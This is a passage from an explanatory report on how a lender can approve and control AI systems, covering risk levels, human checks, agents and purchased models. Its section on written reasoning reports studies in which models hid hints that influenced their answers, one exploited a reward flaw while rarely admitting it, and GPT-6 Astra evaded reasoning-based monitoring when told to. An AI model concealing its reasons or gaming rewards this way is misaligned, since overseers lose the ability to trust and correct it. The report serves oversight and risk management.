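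Language models proposed for ten different jobs would therefore all score 4. ASIFMA raised the same problem about agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions. It argued that calling every agent complex makes complexity less useful for assessing risk.

The lender's grid already uses impact and reliance, so email drafting is at level 1 and loan recommendations are at level 4. But the grid has no other levels for language models. A model that copies a salary from a bank statement would also be at level 4, because a wrong salary can lead the lender to wrongly refuse a loan, even though an underwriter can check the figure in seconds.

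### What can separate them

The approver can ask what the system may do without a person, whether the lender could undo a mistake in time, and whether anyone can check the output before it takes effect. Here are the answers for five uses of the same language model:

| Use | What the system may do | Can the lender undo a mistake? | Can a person check the output first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email to a colleague | Write text that an employee sends | Yes, before sending | Yes, by reading it |
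| Copy a salary from a bank statement | Fill in one field | Yes, until the loan decision | Yes, against the statement |
| Recommend a loan decision | Influence an underwriter | Partly, as a refused applicant may borrow elsewhere | Only the facts it cites |
| Refuse applications | Decide and send the letter | Partly, and only if somebody notices | No |
| Pay out approved loans | Move money | Rarely, once the borrower has spent it | No, unless a person releases each payment |

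The lender could first base the level on the most harmful thing the system is allowed to do. It could then lower the level if people can check every output before it takes effect and tests show that they catch mistakes. The salary reader would drop to level 2, but the loan recommendation would stay at level 4 because underwriters can check only part of it.

Analysts might understate these answers, as they might understate reliance. "An employee sends the email" could describe someone who reads a single draft before sending it or someone who selects 500 drafts and clicks "send all". The approval should therefore limit how many outputs one person may release per hour.

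Some banks already assess each use of AI rather than the model. According to The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*, the Singapore bank DBS assesses each use for materiality. Its generative coding assistant, CodeBuddy, has human oversight, strict data controls and a phased launch. Code is fairly well suited to human oversight because a developer can test it before anyone depends on it.

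### Checking a result without understanding the model

A person can sometimes verify that an output is correct without knowing how the model produced it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems.

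Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician can rely on that check without knowing anything about the network's parameters. She also doesn't need the summaries of the model's reasoning that OpenAI released for ten families, because the proof contains every step the conclusion depends on.

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so a mathematician must still check that this statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that Lean's check can't show whether a result is new or important.

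About 42% of the main results had a Lean version when Techno-Science reported on them, and specialists need to check the rest. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI has also warned that some of the October results without Lean versions could contain problems. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts, leaving 719, after somebody found a sign error in a proof. It also revised 14 others.

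A person can also take responsibility for a checked result without having found it. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, OpenAI accepted responsibility for the correctness of ten results whose arguments its model had generated. It had helped prepare the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean. An approver at the lender could do the same, but only where a comparable check exists.

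The value of a check depends on how many wrong outputs get past it. Let $w$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $m$ the share of wrong outputs that pass the check, and $a$ the share of right outputs that pass. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then

$$\frac{wm}{wm + (1-w)a}$$

Suppose a model gets 90% of its proofs wrong, but a Lean check, together with a careful reading of the formal statement, accepts one in 10,000 of the wrong proofs and all of the correct ones. About one in 1,100 accepted proofs is then wrong. Suppose a lending model gets 8% of applications wrong, and its underwriters miss 60% of the errors and accept 95% of the correct outputs, as in the planted-error example. About one in 19 accepted outputs is then wrong. With a good enough check, the lender could use a very unreliable model safely, although this would waste a lot of computing.

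A loan recommendation has no such check. Suppose the language model advises refusal because the applicant's salary stopped in March, she has no savings account, and her spending suggests financial stress. The underwriter can confirm in seconds that the salary stopped. The claim about savings is harder to check, because the underwriter would have to read every statement to be sure there were no transfers to another account. There is no agreed test for "financial stress", and no later result will show whether the refusal was right.

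If the lender uses the model only to extract figures, the lender could replace the regression with a written rule, such as refusing anyone whose rent and debt payments exceed 60% of take-home pay. Anyone could then check the whole decision, but the lender would miss any warning sign the rule doesn't cover.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. An underwriter could use this text as she would a colleague's notes, to see which facts led to the recommendation, but only if it includes what influenced the answer.

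In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI developer Anthropic tested whether models mention what influenced their answers when they write out their reasoning. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

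Both models' reasoning included the hint less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so an underwriter shouldn't assume that a long, detailed account is complete.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks it mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

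These models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The models could also use the hints easily without intermediate steps. A model may be more likely to write down what matters when a problem requires such steps, as assessing six months of bank statements might.

More recent evidence gives the lender little reason to be less cautious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that a person or another system was less able to detect what Astra was doing from its written reasoning than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information.

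OpenAI based this mostly on tests in which it had instructed the model to avoid detection. It also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra normally hides its reasons, and summarizing documents for a lender is very different from those tests. But OpenAI took the trend seriously and concluded that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on reading its reasoning.

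Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which the company did not intend. If a lender's approval relied on underwriters reading the model's reasoning, a newer model could leave them with less to read, even if it conceals nothing.

The underwriter can still use written reasoning to decide what to check. If it mentions a returned payment on 9 May, she can look for that payment. But she shouldn't conclude that the payment caused the recommendation, or that nothing else did.

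The lender can measure disclosure by taking 200 of its closed applications, making a copy of each with a small regular payment to a church added, and running both versions. Suppose the recommendation changes in 12 cases and the reasoning mentions the payment in three of them. Some of those changes may be chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same request, so the lender should also run the unaltered files twice. If the payment caused the changes, the model is using religion in lending decisions, and underwriters who relied on its reasoning would miss this in nine of the 12 cases.

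### Agents

An agent combines a language model with tools. It can search or edit records, send messages, and choose its next step based on the results. If the lender lets an agent process applications, an underwriter may see only the final result of 20 steps. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, about a third of applications will contain at least one wrong step ($1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$). ASIFMA asked Singapore's regulator for guidance on how risks grow along a chain of agents.

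The approver should therefore approve a list of actions as well as a model. The lender might let the agent read an applicant's file and request a missing payslip by itself, require an underwriter to confirm a refusal, and give the agent no access to the payment system. The agent's technical permissions should match the list, because a written instruction not to make payments is a weak control if the agent has a password that lets it make them.

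Requiring confirmation for every action would recreate the problem with human review, because the underwriter would soon approve requests by habit. An agent that asks about five actions on each of 40 applications a day would make 200 requests. It is better to require confirmation only for actions the lender can't easily undo.

Actions that are easy to undo one at a time can be hard to undo in bulk. An agent might change the recorded income of 3,000 customers overnight. An employee could restore any one record, but the lender would have to work out which changes were wrong and which loan decisions had already used them. Limiting the agent to 50 changes a day and logging the old values would keep the number of errors small enough to correct.

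The approval should also name somebody who can stop the agent. ASIFMA told the regulator that a "kill switch" may not be feasible for some designs, and asked when narrower controls, such as limiting the rate of actions or disabling part of the system, would be enough. For the lender's agent, it might be enough to block letters and record changes but still let it read files. Staff should practise stopping the agent before launch, because a stop halfway through an application could leave a customer with a refusal on file and no letter.

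ASIFMA also asked whether firms must list agents separately if they run on one underlying system. It worried that the inventory would become unmanageable. The lender could group agents that have the same permissions and purpose, and list an agent separately once it can do something the others can't.

The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, the US guidance on model risk, because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers the lender's regression and boosted trees but not its language model, which is the hardest of the three to understand.

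The exclusion doesn't exempt banks from managing the risk. The agencies say a bank's existing governance should determine the controls for systems outside the guidance, and Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, reads this to mean that general risk management expectations still apply to them. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now sort out many concerns about agents on their own. The agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative models and agents, but had not done so as of July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

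Singapore's final guidelines cover every form of AI, so firms there must include agents. The Business Times reports that the regulator plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful. The regulator also worked with industry on a white paper published in July. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) says the white paper proposes a framework to govern what agents do in financial services. A firm that deploys an agent before the consultation will probably have to revise its approval rules.

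### Buying a model that the lender can't inspect

Even when a supplier keeps a model secret, the model's complexity affects how much the buyer can find out by testing. If the lender knows that a supplier's model is a logistic regression, it can convert each probability back into the total behind it:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{12}x_{12}$$

For the applicant with one missed payment, the model gives 11.9%, and the total is −2.00. If the lender submits the same application without the missed payment, the model gives 5.2% and the total is −2.90. The difference, 0.90, is the weight for a missed payment. The lender can find all 13 weights by submitting the original application and then changing each of the 12 inputs in turn.

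This works only if the supplier gives precise scores, lets the lender vary each input separately and doesn't forbid such testing in its contract. It wouldn't work for boosted trees, where the effect of a missed payment depends on the other inputs, or for a language model. The lender can still test those systems without the supplier's code, by measuring accuracy on its own past loans and planting errors to see whether its underwriters catch them.

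SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and other agencies, recognises that suppliers may withhold code, data or methods, but says the principles of model risk management still apply. Good practice includes having the bank's own staff or outsiders validate the product, and learning about its design, development data and performance. The bank should also compare the product's outputs with real outcomes and document any changes it makes to suit its business. Because of the exclusion, this advice doesn't formally apply to a purchased language model, but a bank would be sensible to follow it anyway.

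Under Singapore's final guidelines, the firm remains accountable for AI that a supplier develops or runs. The Straits Times reports that, before buying, the firm should assess how transparent and explainable the model is and have plans for unexpected behaviour. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* adds that firms should obtain enough assurance from the supplier, assess whether the AI suits the intended use, and add their own controls where the assurance falls short. If the risk is still too high, the firm should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. According to the newspaper, these expectations belong to the second phase, which begins in October 2028.

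Buyers object that they can't control the parts of a system they can't see. ASIFMA argued that suppliers should answer for the parts they control, and asked how a firm should judge whether a supplier's disclosure is "inadequate". Its members would benefit from a narrower duty, but the question is fair, since no supplier of a large language model is likely to give a lender its training data. A workable test is whether the lender has enough evidence to complete the approval record. If the lender can't say how often the product is wrong on its own applicants, the disclosure is inadequate for that use.

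A lender can also start using AI without buying it. CNPLaw's *Evolving regulatory expectations for AI risk management for financial institutions* uses the term "silent creeping" for AI features that suppliers add to ordinary business software without explicit governance by the buyer. For example, the lender's customer database might gain a button that summarises an applicant's past phone calls, and underwriters could be using the summaries the next morning without anyone's approval.

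ASIFMA warned that if the full rules applied to every supplier that uses AI, they would cover a vast range of services. The lender could limit the work by checking whether a feature's output can affect a decision about a customer. The call summaries can affect such a decision, so the lender should switch the button off until somebody approves it. The lender can review a supplier's use of AI to sort its own invoices later.

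### When the supplier changes the model

An approval covers the system the lender tested. A supplier may later replace the model without changing the product's name, and ASIFMA reports that firms worry about frequent, unannounced changes to third-party AI.

The evidence about a model can change even if the model doesn't. After releasing Astra, OpenAI (2026) kept a log of revisions to the model's system card, which reports its test results. On 22 September it corrected Astra's results on a set of health evaluations that it had originally misconfigured, and updated some of its alignment evaluations. On 29 September it added information about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra.

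A hospital that had approved Astra on 10 September, citing the original health results, would need to check whether the corrected figures still supported its decision. It would also need a new approval before its staff could use dots, even though Astra was already on its list, because an always-on agent can do things that a question-answering tool can't. Keeping a dated copy of the supplier's evidence with the approval record makes such differences easier to find.

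A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes and keep the old version available while the lender tests the new one. If the supplier won't agree, the lender can check for changes by running the same 200 closed applications through the model every week. A language model's recommendations may vary a little between runs, so the lender should first measure how many usually change. If four usually change and one week 14 do, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the lender should suspend the model's recommendations and investigate.

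If the new version gives almost the same recommendations as the old one, checking a sample of the files may be enough. If the new version also writes its reasons differently, a sample check and a new underwriter test may be enough. The approver should decide in advance what staff will use if the supplier withdraws the old version before the tests are finished. For loan decisions, the lender can go back to the regression.

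### How AI developers approve a release

AI developers also have approval levels, but theirs depend mainly on what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger protections against misuse, tighter security around its copies of the model, and monitoring of Astra's actions when it uses tools. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. The lender similarly separates permission to develop a model from permission to use it.

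The level depends on what a model can do, not on its number of parameters. A smaller model that could do the same things would need the same protections, and a larger model would not need them if it couldn't do those things.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the roles in approving a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process and can reverse the decision. OpenAI's overview of Astra's safety doesn't name the person who approved the model's release. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the equivalent decision together. Developers revise these policies often, so a buyer should check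 the current one.

Both companies therefore combined expert advice with senior approval, as the lender's level 4 does. They also shared its weakness, because the chief executive who decides whether a model is safe enough runs a company that earns money by releasing it. OpenAI's board committee partly addresses this, if its members have the time and expertise to disagree.

A developer's approval can't replace the lender's. OpenAI didn't need to know anything about personal loans to decide whether it could release Astra without unacceptable harm. The lender has to decide whether its underwriters would notice if Astra attributed a stranger's missed payment to an applicant. Astra's cybersecurity level matters to the lender mainly if it plans to give the model access to its systems. The approver would then need advice from a security specialist as well as from people who understand lending.
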